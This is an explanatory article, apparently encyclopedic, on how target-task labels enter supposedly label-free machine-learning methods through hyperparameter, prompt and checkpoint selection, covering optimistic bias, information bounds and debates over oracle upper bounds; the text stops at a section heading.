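# Hidden target-task supervision through hyperparameter and checkpoint selection

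## How labels reach a model through the choice of settings and checkpoints

Many machine-learning methods are described as needing no labelled examples from the task on which they succeed. This usually means that no label from that task is used to adjust the model's weights. But developers also choose things like the learning rate, the wording of a prompt and when to stop training, and they often choose by comparing scores on that same task. Those scores depend on labels, so the choices do too. Hidden target-task supervision is label information that enters a method through such choices and is left out of the method's description.

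The target task is the task, domain, language or environment on which developers claim success. A zero-label claim is a claim that a method used no labels or measured outcomes from the target task. Researchers in several fields make such claims, or weaker versions of them, and each field uses its own terms.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, defines a zero-shot test as one that gives the model an instruction in ordinary language and no worked examples. A few-shot test adds some worked examples to the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and does not update the weights. Few-shot learning is "true" if those examples are also the only labels used to choose the prompt, and "tuned" if other labels are used. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) defines unsupervised domain adaptation as training on labelled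 data from a source domain and unlabelled data from a different but related target domain. If some target labels are used too, the adaptation is semi-supervised. Domain generalization is stricter and uses no target examples, even unlabelled ones.

Offline reinforcement learning aims to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from recorded data without acting in the environment. Rewards measured in the environment play the role of labels. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "zero-shot offline RL" for training one policy and deploying it without a prior trial. They found that many papers in the field used settings tuned through extensive, undocumented trials in the environment. Theirs is the only one of these definitions that covers selection. The others cover only what goes into the training run or the prompt, so a developer can satisfy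 them while repeatedly using target labels to choose settings and checkpoints.

### From labelled photos to a published score

Suppose a research group wants a classifier for drawings of ten kinds of object. It has thousands of labelled photos of the same ten kinds and plenty of drawings, but officially no labels for the drawings. The group picks an adaptation method called DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks). One part of the network turns each picture into a list of features. From these features, an object classifier learns to name the objects in the labelled photos, and a domain classifier learns to tell photos from drawings. Training adjusts the features to make the object classifier more accurate and the domain classifier less accurate, in the hope that the object classifier will then work on drawings too.

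DANN has hyperparameters, settings that are not learned during training, such as the learning rate and the weight of the domain classifier's loss. Nobody knows good values in advance, so the group tries twenty combinations. It trains with each combination for five epochs (passes through the data) and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after every epoch, which produces 100 models in total.

The group must now pick one of its 100 models. The benchmark that supplied the drawings includes labels for 1,000 of them, intended for scoring the final results. The group measures all 100 models on these labelled drawings, finds that the third checkpoint of the fourteenth combination does best, and publishes its accuracy as "unsupervised". The group used the labels to choose this model, although it never used them to update any weights.

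Model selection means choosing among hyperparameters, prompts, checkpoints or algorithms by a score. It is oracle selection when the score is labelled or measured performance on the target task, which a real user of a label-free method would not have. That user would need a validator, a score meant to rank models on the target task without its labels.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, ran pipelines of this kind with 100 random settings for each adaptation method and 20 checkpoints from each run. On the photo-to-sketch task in the DomainNet126 benchmark, a model with no adaptation scored 47.9%, and DANN with oracle selection scored 57.7%. With the validator that suited DANN best, accuracy on held-out photos, the result fell back to 47.9% because that validator ranked the unadapted model first.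 A user without labelled sketches would therefore have gained nothing from DANN, despite the roughly ten-point gain reported with the oracle. Some of the 9.8 points may be luck, since the oracle used the same labels to choose the model and to score it. The loss also varies a great deal by method. For MCC, giving up the oracle on the same task lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

Oracle selection can make a label-free method appear to outperform training on labelled target data. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) covers adaptation between two phases of ADNI, an Alzheimer's imaging study. Accuracy was 88.2% without adaptation. The best adapted checkpoint, chosen using target labels from all the algorithms' runs, reached 93.2%, compared with 90.9% for a model trained on labelled target data.

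Most papers on unsupervised domain adaptation select checkpoints with the oracle, according to Musgrave and colleagues. *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* (2022) lists five earlier papers that reported the best target accuracy reached at any point in training, and *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) says the same of every competing method in its comparison. Earlier work frequently omits how it chose hyperparameters, as *RLSbench* (2023) points out, so readers often cannot rule out that they were chosen on the test set.

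### Luck and real improvement in the winner's score

Choosing a model with target labels can raise its score in two ways. Optimistic bias is the part of the increase that comes from luck on the examples used for selection, and selection gain is the real improvement from choosing a better model. Only selection gain remains on fresh target data.

Suppose first that all 100 models have a true accuracy of exactly 80% and make independent errors, so their measured accuracies differ only by luck. On 1,000 drawings, the standard error of a measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring model's measured accuracy is therefore about 3.2 points above its true accuracy on average, even though the model is no better than one picked at random.

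Now suppose the true accuracies differ, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 4 points. A group that could see the true values would pick a model about 10 points (2.51 × 4) better than the average one. This gain would carry over to new drawings, which the chosen model would classify with about 90% accuracy. A user with the same 100 checkpoints but no labels and no validator can do no better than choose at random, and should expect 80%.

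In practice, measured accuracies combine true differences between models with noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for separating them. Write s for the standard deviation of the true accuracies, e for the standard error and κ for the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (2.51 for K = 100). The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is then κ√(s² + e²). A share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is selection gain, and the rest is optimistic bias. If e is treated as equal for all models, the running example gives the following values, in percentage points.

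| Labelled drawings | Standard error | Luck, all models equal | Real gain, true spread of 4 points | Luck, true spread of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

As the number of labelled drawings grows, luck's contribution to the score shrinks towards zero, while the selection gain gradually rises to its maximum because the choice becomes more reliable. A large test set therefore addresses the concern that a published score is inflated, but the method has still used target labels.

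Experiments support the claim that luck inflates the winning score less when the selection set is larger. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best on a small, reused set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points, and with 256, by 1 to 5. A theoretical analysis, *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), also finds that the bias can shrink. It builds up while the candidates are nearly tied and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead.

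The independence assumption matters too, and real models violate it. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the top score is overstated on 14 leaderboards for language models, and finds between 0.09 and 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with 173 entries, the two joint leaders scored 79.2%, with an estimated overstatement of 0.9 points. The same calculation for 173 equally good and independent models would give nearly 5 points, but some leaderboard entries are plainly better than others, and they tend to fail on the same tasks. Checkpoints from a single training run are presumably even more alike, so 3.2 points is probably a high estimate of the luck in the photo-and-drawing example.

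### What a choice among K candidates can convey

A guarantee that holds without any assumption of normal distributions or independent models is also available. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that its measured accuracy on n examples misses the true one by more than ε at no more than 2exp(−2nε²). For K fixed candidates the probability that any of them misses by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability d and solving for ε gives

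ε = √( ln(2K/d) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 drawings and d = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 points for a single model, 6.4 for 100 and 9.4 for a million. It grows slowly because the number of candidates appears inside a logarithm. Narrowing the margin takes many more labelled examples. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) states the bound as the test set size needed for a given margin. By that formula, a margin of one point for 100 models takes about 41,000 labelled drawings.

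The candidates must be fixed before anyone looks at the scores. A group that uses the results from its first five settings to devise the sixth breaks this condition. In the worst case, the error then grows like √(K/n) instead of √(ln K / n), as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) explains. Errors in practice have been smaller than the worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes this partly to models making the same mistakes, which leaves fewer distinct chances for a model to score well by luck.

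The logarithm can be read as an amount of information. Identifying one of K candidates takes at most log₂ K bits. If the candidates are fixed, the final model depends on the target labels only through which candidate is chosen, so the choice conveys at most log₂ K bits about those labels. For 100 models, the limit is 6.6 bits. A single label from ten equally common kinds of object carries 3.3 bits, so the group's whole search, which consulted 1,000 labelled drawings, conveys no more label information than two of them would. For Musgrave and colleagues' 2,000 candidates per method, the limit is 11 bits.

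*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyzes choices that depend on earlier results, and names hyperparameter tuning as a prominent case. If everything an analyst has learned from a test set fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible outcomes, and the argument for candidates fixed in advance applies to all of them at once. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) pictures the process as a tree in which the analyst follows one branch. Each look at a score on n examples has n + 1 possible results, so every further look multiplies the number of branches.

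*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) estimates how much an entire line of research could have overfit its test set. It counts the bits of description an expert would need to reproduce a model if the expert knew everything known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. The image classifier ResNet-152 takes 426 bits, or 729 if the design of its predecessor AlexNet also counts as learned from the test set. With 50,000 test images, the 426-bit description caps the true error at 7.4%, compared with a measured 4.5%, so years of collective tuning on the test set could have made the measured error at most about three points too low.

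### Why a few bits can be worth ten points

These bounds all limit optimistic bias but not selection gain. Suppose the group has two checkpoints, one that recognises 48% of drawings and one that recognises 58%, and cannot tell which is which. One bit of information from the labels is enough to identify the better checkpoint, a difference of ten percentage points. Training on photos and unlabelled drawings has already produced that checkpoint, and the bit is used only to select it. The gain from a bit therefore depends on how much the candidates differ in accuracy.

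*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) bounds the bias of a selected result by σ√(2I), where σ is the noise in one score and I, which the paper calls "bad information", measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise in all the scores. For 100 equal and independent models, I is at its maximum, ln 100, and the bound is 3.8 points, slightly above the 3.2 calculated earlier. When one model is far better than the others, almost any sample of drawings would lead to the same choice, so the choice hardly depends on noise and the bound drops towards zero. The group still needed labels to learn which model that was, so evidence that a published score holds up on fresh drawings doesn't show how much the labels helped.

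Candidate settings and checkpoints often differ widely in performance. *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?* (2023), a paper on checkpoint choice, reports that one method lost more than 17% accuracy during training on a single DomainNet task. Keeping the last checkpoint would have given a much worse model than stopping at the right time. The choice of prompt can matter as much. *Jolia* (2026), which presents a model for CT scans, tested several such models with eight zero-shot prompt templates. For some models, the best and worst templates differed by up to 24 points in AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 50 and perfection 100. Choosing one of eight templates takes three bits of information. *Jolia* calls best-prompt selection unfair and averages over the templates instead.

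Selection also needs few labels. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) covers models that adjust themselves to unlabelled data while in use. In most cases, 100 randomly chosen target labels were enough to find settings whose accuracy was within 1% of that reached by full oracle selection. A developer who briefly checks settings against a hundred labelled examples may therefore get nearly all the benefit of full oracle selection.

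Experiments are needed to tell how much of this benefit a user could recover without labels. *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2024) reports a synthetic-to-real task on which the last checkpoint scored 60.9, the best checkpoint chosen by a label-free validator scored 64.2, and the oracle's choice scored 65.9. Labels added 1.7 points over the best label-free choice on that task, while in the DANN example they accounted for the whole improvement.

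### Selection is different from contamination

Contamination, a more familiar way for test data to spoil a result, means that test examples appear in the training data, so a model may have memorised the answers. Developers look for it by searching the training data for overlaps. GPT-3's developers did this systematically and found a minimal effect on most datasets. They also tried several numbers of worked examples on development sets (labelled data set aside for such trials) and used the best number on the test set. For three multiple-choice datasets, they adopted a different scoring rule because it did better on the development set. An overlap search cannot detect these choices because they leave no trace in the training data.

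*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's image classifier CLIP, treats duplicated images and validation-set queries as separate problems. Its overlap analysis covered 35 datasets and found that duplicated images raised overall accuracy by at most 0.6%. Its limitations section acknowledges that the developers "repeatedly queried performance on full validation sets" while building a zero-shot system, and that these sets often hold thousands of examples, which is unrealistic for true zero-shot use. The paper does not quantify the effect of these queries.

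The remedies also differ. Removing duplicates from the training data addresses contamination but not selection. A private test set keeps its examples out of training data, but Xu and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model still benefits from luck, which comes from sampling noise. Scoring the model once on fresh target examples, after all choices are final, reveals whether memorised answers or luck inflated its earlier scores. The selection gain remains on fresh examples because the chosen model is better at the target task. Only a record of how the developers chose it, including how often they looked at target scores (their query budget), can show that labels were involved.

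## The view that choosing with target labels is supervision

Some researchers hold that a method tuned with target labels has used those labels, so its developers may not call it label-free. In domain adaptation, Jin, Calland and colleagues (2017) argue in *Parameter Reference Loss for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that adaptation tuned with target labels is by definition not unsupervised. Adaptation methods are more sensitive to their settings than ordinary supervised methods, which makes it hard to skip tuning altogether. Jin and colleagues therefore say researchers should choose hyperparameters without target labels, fix the number of epochs in advance, and evaluate the last checkpoint, however it performs. Methods that train unstably do badly under these rules, which Jin and colleagues accept because stability might matter more in real use than a possible gain in accuracy.

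### Three settings for few-shot learning

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, give the view a precise form. Let A be a learning algorithm, including its architecture, hyperparameters and prompt. Given a training set T and random factors R, such as the order of the examples, A produces a model. L is that model's loss on a validation set V of examples it has not seen. The best algorithm has the lowest expected loss,

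EL(A, R) = E[ L( A(T, R); V ) ],

where E is the average over training and validation sets from the task. Developers cannot compute this average exactly, so they estimate it from labelled examples and pick the algorithm with the lowest estimate. Perez and colleagues distinguish three settings by where those examples come from.

In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the examples come from many tasks. The developer has a small training set and a small validation set for each task, and looks for an algorithm that does well across them. Tuned few-shot learning uses a single task. The model learns from a few examples, while the developer compares prompts or checkpoints on a large validation set from the same task. Perez and colleagues put GPT-3 in this category because its developers ran trials on development sets. In true few-shot learning, the developer has only the few examples and must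 also use them for selection, for instance by cross-validation, which means training on some and testing on the rest in rotation. Perez and colleagues found that selecting prompts this way was only slightly better than choosing them at random.

On this view, tuned few-shot learning does not qualify as few-shot learning. A developer with a large validation set could train on it, so a tuned method should be compared with ordinary supervised learning on the same total number of training and validation examples, |T| + |V|. If a prompt contains 5 worked examples and its developers chose it using 1,000 others, the supervised model should be trained on all 1,005. The total includes "all examples used to decide on any aspect of learning", which covers training objectives and architecture as well as prompts.

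Zero-shot claims can also fail under this rule. Perez and colleagues noticed in CLIP's published code that its developers had tuned prompts and class names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. CLIP's developers reported a 5% accuracy gain from tuning the prompts alone. A user with a new set of categories and no labels could not repeat that tuning. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) similarly argues that tuning on a large validation set is inappropriate in few-shot work because real users have trouble getting the extra labels.

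### Selection as part of the algorithm

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) bases its argument on the algorithm rather than the number of labels. It calls model selection, which researchers tend to treat as a detail of experimental design, "a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model", because any parameter of a model can be renamed a hyperparameter. Labels determine a parameter's value whether gradient descent sets it or a developer tries many values and keeps the one that scores best.

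In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) took a trained image classifier and added a random constant, called a bias, to its score for each class. They did this many times, kept the ten versions that scored best on labelled validation images, and combined their predictions by voting. On Waterbirds, a two-class benchmark of bird photos, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by 5.0 points. They then computed the biases with a formula that compares how often each class occurs in the validation labels with how often the classifier predicts it, and got the same gain. Both procedures used validation labels to move the threshold between the two classes, although most researchers would call the first tuning and the second fitting.

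If selection is learning, then like all learning it needs assumptions about how the target relates to the training data. Choosing the model that does best on held-out photos assumes that the target resembles the photos. Holding out one training domain at a time, and choosing the settings that do best on average, assumes that the target comes from the same pool as the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider choosing these assumptions central to research on domain generalization. They call an algorithm without a selection rule incomplete because it leaves that choice open, and they hold its inventors responsible for supplying the rule. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) teaches this requirement as a guard against leaking test information.

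By this reasoning, DANN with selection on held-out photos and DANN with oracle selection are two different algorithms, and only the first is label-free.

### When tuning becomes training

One way to test the renaming argument is to enlarge the search until nobody would deny that it is training. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) presents a method that makes this possible. One use is to tune weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero. Normally a single hyperparameter sets the strength of the penalty, but this method can give each weight its own hyperparameter. The algorithm repeatedly takes a few ordinary training steps, estimates how changing each hyperparameter would affect the validation loss, and adjusts all of them to lower it. The hyperparameters therefore follow a gradient computed from the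 validation labels, even though those labels never enter the training loss.

*Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) describes tuning networks' hyperparameters with 50 training images and 50 validation images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. One of the networks, AlexNet, had more than 50 million hyperparameters. The tuned networks classified every validation image correctly but did much worse on test images. Fifty labels from ten equally common classes hold about 166 bits, which millions of hyperparameters can easily memorise. *Efficient hyperparameter optimization by way of PAC-Bayes bound minimization* (2020) reports the same pattern with 12 million hyperparameters. Lorraine and colleagues also found that a search this large needs a large validation set, much as a large network needs a large training set.

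Selection can also replace gradient-based training. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) make up to 5,000 copies of a language model, add different random noise to all the weights of each copy, and score the copies on a small labelled set, typically 200 examples from the target task. They keep the best 50 and let them vote on new questions. This procedure, RandOpt, performed about as well as PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods that update weights step by step. RandOpt uses no gradients from the task, but Gan and Isola still call the scoring phase "training". There are about 2^400 ways to choose 50 models out of 5,000, so the choice can convey up to about 400 bits about the labels. Keeping only the best model would convey at most 12.3 bits.

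Searches of this kind overfit, just as training does. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, ranked 200 altered models by their scores on 200 school mathematics problems. Over most of the ranking, models with higher scores also did better on held-out problems. Among the top models, higher scores reflected luck. The selection score climbed from about 80% to 88%, while accuracy stayed flat at roughly 79% on a validation set and 68% on the test set.

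However, labels don't account for all of RandOpt's success. Dufour and colleagues tested it with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, where it raised accuracy from 66.6% to 91.7%. A vote among answers sampled from the unaltered model, with no selection, reached 92.1%. Selection did help a weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which scored 37.4% with RandOpt and at most 34.3% with voting alone.

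These cases show that selection can have the same effect as training and that no natural boundary separates the two, but not every selection is equivalent to training. Choosing among three prompts conveys at most 1.6 bits, which is too little to memorise a validation set. The rule of adding |V| to the number of examples ignores this difference. For the group with 100 candidate models, it would count all 1,000 labelled drawings, although the group's choice conveyed no more information than two labels would. The rule makes more sense as a measure of how many labels a user would need to repeat the procedure, but even then it can be too high, since a hundred labels are often enough for selection.

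### The objection from inherited settings

A strict standard may rule out too much. Researchers usually start from an architecture that worked, copy a learning rate from an earlier paper and drop ideas that failed on common benchmarks, and all of these decisions depend on somebody's labels.

Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues (2020), in *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning*, discuss this problem for translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without parallel data (sentences paired with their translations). They share the strict view, saying that any systematic use of parallel data in development disqualifies a method as unsupervised. But they also call completely blind development "unrealistic", because development always needs some cross-lingual signal. Some researchers tune on a different language pair, which does have parallel data. Others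 tune on the target pair with a validator that uses only unpaired text, but developing that validator required parallel data. The standard test dictionaries for word translation had no validation set, so Artetxe and colleagues presume that researchers used the test set to guide development to some extent.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) makes the related point that benchmarks are "stateful", meaning that every new attempt draws on the published test results of earlier ones. Those results may come from tuning on the labels used for the final score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) says this is common on ImageNet and on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, where researchers use a public validation or development split in place of the official test set. *Position* (2026), which concerns visual learning, extends the objection by arguing that data curation, pre-training and the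 design of image augmentations also involve supervision.

Perez and colleagues anticipate part of the problem. They bar settings that earlier researchers tuned with validation examples from the same benchmark, and ask developers to retune using only the few examples given. This is hard to do thoroughly. When they tested the ADAPET method in the true few-shot setting, they reselected its checkpoint and one other hyperparameter and avoided its tuned prompts, but they kept the underlying algorithm, which its developers had built with the help of validation examples.

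The objection is weaker when inherited settings are examined one at a time. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) tried five learning rates on three text-classification datasets. The same two values did best on all three, and earlier researchers had usually used those values too. Researchers would very likely have arrived at the same default even if one of the three datasets had never existed, so the default carries almost no information about that dataset's labels. CLIP's ImageNet prompts are different, because its developers tuned them on ImageNet itself. *Position* also counts as supervision some human knowledge that isn't label information from the target, such as knowing that a mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat. Using that knowledge is consistent with a zero-label claim.

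Requiring a complete algorithm leaves a loophole. The requirement seems to avoid the regress because any selection rule that a user can follow satisfies it, wherever the rule came from. But the group with the photos and drawings could then publish its winning settings and stopping point as the method's fixed defaults. The algorithm would be complete and would need no labels from future users, yet its score on the same drawings would still depend on the drawings' labels. The requirement therefore also has to limit which labels can shape the rule.

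### Where to draw the line

That limit could cover the labels of the target task, those of related tasks as well, or all the labels in a field's history.

| Labels that may not shape the method | What developers may still use | What a paper can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the target task | Labelled data from related tasks | It works on a new task if settings carry over from similar tasks |
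| Those of the target and of related tasks | Unlabelled data, general defaults and any examples the setting allows | It works even where no similar task has labels |
| All those in the field's history | Theory and general knowledge | It owes nothing to earlier results |

A paper can meet the limit on target labels and say so precisely. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), on choosing software tools for a given task, states that it used no target labels for training, calibration, early stopping or hyperparameter selection. A complete statement should also cover settings inherited from earlier work on the same benchmark, as Perez and colleagues ask.

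Related tasks can then supply the settings. Artetxe and colleagues recommend developing on one language pair and testing on others, though they warn that the best settings may not carry over. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* also permits settings fixed in advance on a different dataset. *Extending Music Annotation Schemas* (2026) uses 45 familiar musical attributes to choose settings for new ones. The claim in the first row of the table extends only to tasks that differ no more than the ones tested. For example, settings that carry over from some musical attributes to others are little evidence that the same approach would work for speech.

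Schick and Schütze used three text-classification datasets to develop rules for PET, a method that trains a language model with several hand-written prompts. They then applied the rules to RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks with 50 labelled examples each and no labelled development or test set. PET averaged 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert people. On one task, a model gave the same answer to every training example, so they doubled its training steps, which required no held-out labels. Researchers can therefore have a working method even if held-out target labels are banned.

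Schick and Schütze call this true few-shot learning. By Perez and colleagues' definitions it is multi-distribution, because labels from other datasets guided the choices, and its results are not directly comparable with those of a method that had only the 50 examples. This distinction matters to a user who has no similar labelled task to learn from, for example in a language with few annotated texts. For most users, the ban on target labels is the more useful standard, provided that the paper lists the related tasks it relied on. The ban rules out using labels that these users lack, and others can check much of a paper's compliance against code and earlier papers.

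No modern method could comply with a ban on all past labels. Even on RAFT, Schick and Schütze switched their language model to ALBERT because it had performed better in earlier experiments.

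## The view that target-selected scores are useful upper bounds

Some researchers want papers to report the score that a method reaches under oracle selection, openly labelled as an upper bound on what the method could achieve. A ban on target labels limits what a paper may claim, but it doesn't prevent researchers from also reporting this score. The main case for reporting it comes from cross-lingual transfer, in which developers train a multilingual model on labelled examples in one language, usually English, and test it in others. By convention, they choose the checkpoint on an English development set. Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Don't Use English Dev* that this convention makes the published results somewhat arbitrary.

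### Ten runs with nearly the same English score

Keung and colleagues started from a puzzling discrepancy among four papers that had tested the same model, multilingual BERT (mBERT), on MLDoc, a document classification dataset. The papers reported similar English accuracies, between 93.2% and 94.2%, but their Japanese accuracies ranged from 56.5% to 73.2%.

To find the cause, Keung and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT ten times on 10,000 English documents, with a different random seed each time. They saved a checkpoint after every 2% of the training data and kept the one from each run that did best on the English development set. The ten chosen checkpoints scored between 96.8% and 97.7% in English but between 63.4% and 78.4% in French, a spread of 15 points. The spread was smaller on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where it reached 4.3 points in Thai.

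They then drew pairs of checkpoints whose accuracy in the target language differed by at least half a point, and counted how often the English score differed in the same direction. For Japanese documents it did so 42% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the score on a Japanese development set did so 98% of the time. On XNLI, the English score differed in the same direction as French accuracy 88% of the time, about as often as the score on a French development set did, but it matched the direction of Turkish accuracy only 35% of the time. Keung and colleagues suspect that mBERT loses some of what it learned about other languages while it trains on English alone, so a later checkpoint can be better in English and worse in Japanese.

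Keung and colleagues propose using the target language's development set only to choose a checkpoint. Researchers would still fine-tune on English data and would not tune hyperparameters on target labels. They would report the checkpoint's test accuracy as an oracle result beside the ordinary zero-shot score. Because the labels used to choose the checkpoint are separate from those used to score it, luck in the choice does not inflate the result. Keung and colleagues call this result the maximum achievable zero-shot accuracy, and expect it to be more consistent across experiments because it avoids arbitrarily bad checkpoints.

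Later evidence on consistency is mixed. In *Free Lunch*, Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023) ran five seeds on each of four tasks. On question answering, the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points with oracle selection and 1.0 with English selection. On named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text), it was 1.4 points with oracle selection and 1.1 with English selection.

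### Rationing access to the target labels

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call an algorithm without a selection rule incomplete, but they still publish oracle (target-selected) scores for domain generalization. They think an incomplete algorithm can be a useful step in a research programme, and an oracle score lets researchers study it before anyone has found a selection rule for it. The score would be meaningless without some limit on access to the target data, however, since researchers could train on that data.

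Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit their oracle to 20 queries per algorithm. They draw 20 random hyperparameter settings, train a model with each for the same fixed number of steps, and measure only the final checkpoint of each run on target validation data. This rules out early stopping, which here would mean keeping the checkpoint with the highest target accuracy. A choice among 20 models conveys at most 4.3 bits about the target labels. They still do not consider this a valid way to benchmark algorithms. They ask researchers to label oracle results as such, state how they limited access, and never compare these results with baselines tuned without an oracle.

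Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, a benchmark of ten time-series datasets, found the final-checkpoint rule unsuitable for real data. Nobody knows in advance how many steps a setting needs, so they train past the point of overfitting, and the last checkpoint is then worse than an earlier one. Their variant selects the checkpoint from each run that does best on held-out data from the training domains, then uses target labels to choose among the runs, with the same number of queries as before.

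| Oracle | Hyperparameters | Checkpoint | Looks at target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lingual proposal | Set without target labels | Best on the target development set | One for each saved checkpoint |
| 20-query oracle | Best of 20 settings on target labels | Last | 20 per algorithm and test domain |
| WOODS variant | Best of 20 settings on target labels | Best on held-out data from the training domains | 20 per algorithm and test domain |

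The cross-lingual proposal uses target labels to choose the checkpoint but not the hyperparameters, while the 20-query oracle does the reverse. "Oracle" scores in two papers can therefore come from different selection rules, which is a reason to state the rule along with the score.

### Whether a good model exists and whether anyone can find it

For a method to succeed without target labels, training has to produce a good model and someone has to select it. A poor zero-shot score can come from a failure at either step. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues argue that solving both problems at once may be too hard, and that researchers can work first on producing good models. An oracle score helps with the first problem because it shows whether any candidate is good, whether or not a user could have found it.

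One of Gagnon-Audet and colleagues' synthetic datasets shows the difference. Each signal combines a low and a high frequency, and the model must assign it to one of two classes. The high frequency matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. The low frequency matches it 80% or 90% of the time in the training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain, so a model that relies on it looks best in training and fails on the test. When they selected models on the training domains, all nine algorithms scored about 10%. With the 20-query oracle, ordinary training scored only 12.1%, but VREx, which penalises differences in error between training domains, reached 63.7%. VREx had produced a usable model that training-domain selection passed over, whereas ordinary training had hardly ever produced one.

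Such scores should be compared with chance. On the two other synthetic datasets, which also have two classes, the best oracle scores were 52.7% and 50.6%. A model that had learned nothing would score about 50%, while models that follow the misleading cue score 10%, so the oracle may have selected models that learned nothing. In that case, the scores are no evidence that a good model existed.

The gap between the two scores also shows where better selection could help. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% with selection on the training domains and 68.9% with the oracle. Almost all of this difference comes from two of the seven datasets. The oracle added 6.5 points on Colored MNIST (digits in misleading colours) and 5.5 points on Terra Incognita (wildlife photos). On the other five, it changed the result by at most 1.4 points, so a better selection rule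 could have gained little from the same candidates.

In cross-lingual transfer, the gap can be much larger. *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Chen and Ritter, 2020) compared ways of choosing among 60 fine-tuned versions of mBERT. Using a full target-language development set instead of an English one raised the average score by 1.0 point for labelling parts of speech, and by 7.1 for recognising names in eight languages that mBERT had not seen in pre-training. In Maori, the name-recognition score rose from 28.2 to 55.6 on F1, a measure out of 100 that accounts for both missed names and false alarms. Selecting on English data therefore missed at least one model that was far better at recognising Maori names, and a reader who saw only the 28.2 might wrongly conclude that mBERT cannot transfer this skill to Maori.

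Researchers can also judge validators against an oracle score. Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, tested a validator that chooses summarization checkpoints using translated sentence pairs, without any summaries in the target language. They call the target-selected score an upper bound. English selection fell 3.23 points short of that bound in ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, and their validator fell 0.85 short. The validator therefore recovered about three quarters of the loss from English selection, a fraction that can't be calculated without the upper bound.

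Researchers apply the same reasoning to other parts of a method. *Improving Low-Resource Cross-lingual Parsing with Expected Statistic Regularization* (2022) describes a way to train a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, by pushing its output towards the known statistics of a language. The first experiments, labelled oracle experiments, use accurate statistics for the target language so that errors in the statistics do not obscure the method's potential.

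A gap between the oracle and the zero-shot score does not prove that a better selection rule is possible. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) derives an error bound for an oracle and shows that no procedure that has to adapt to its data can achieve that bound. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are rightly cautious when they call their two-point gap "possible headroom".

### A ceiling only for the candidates searched

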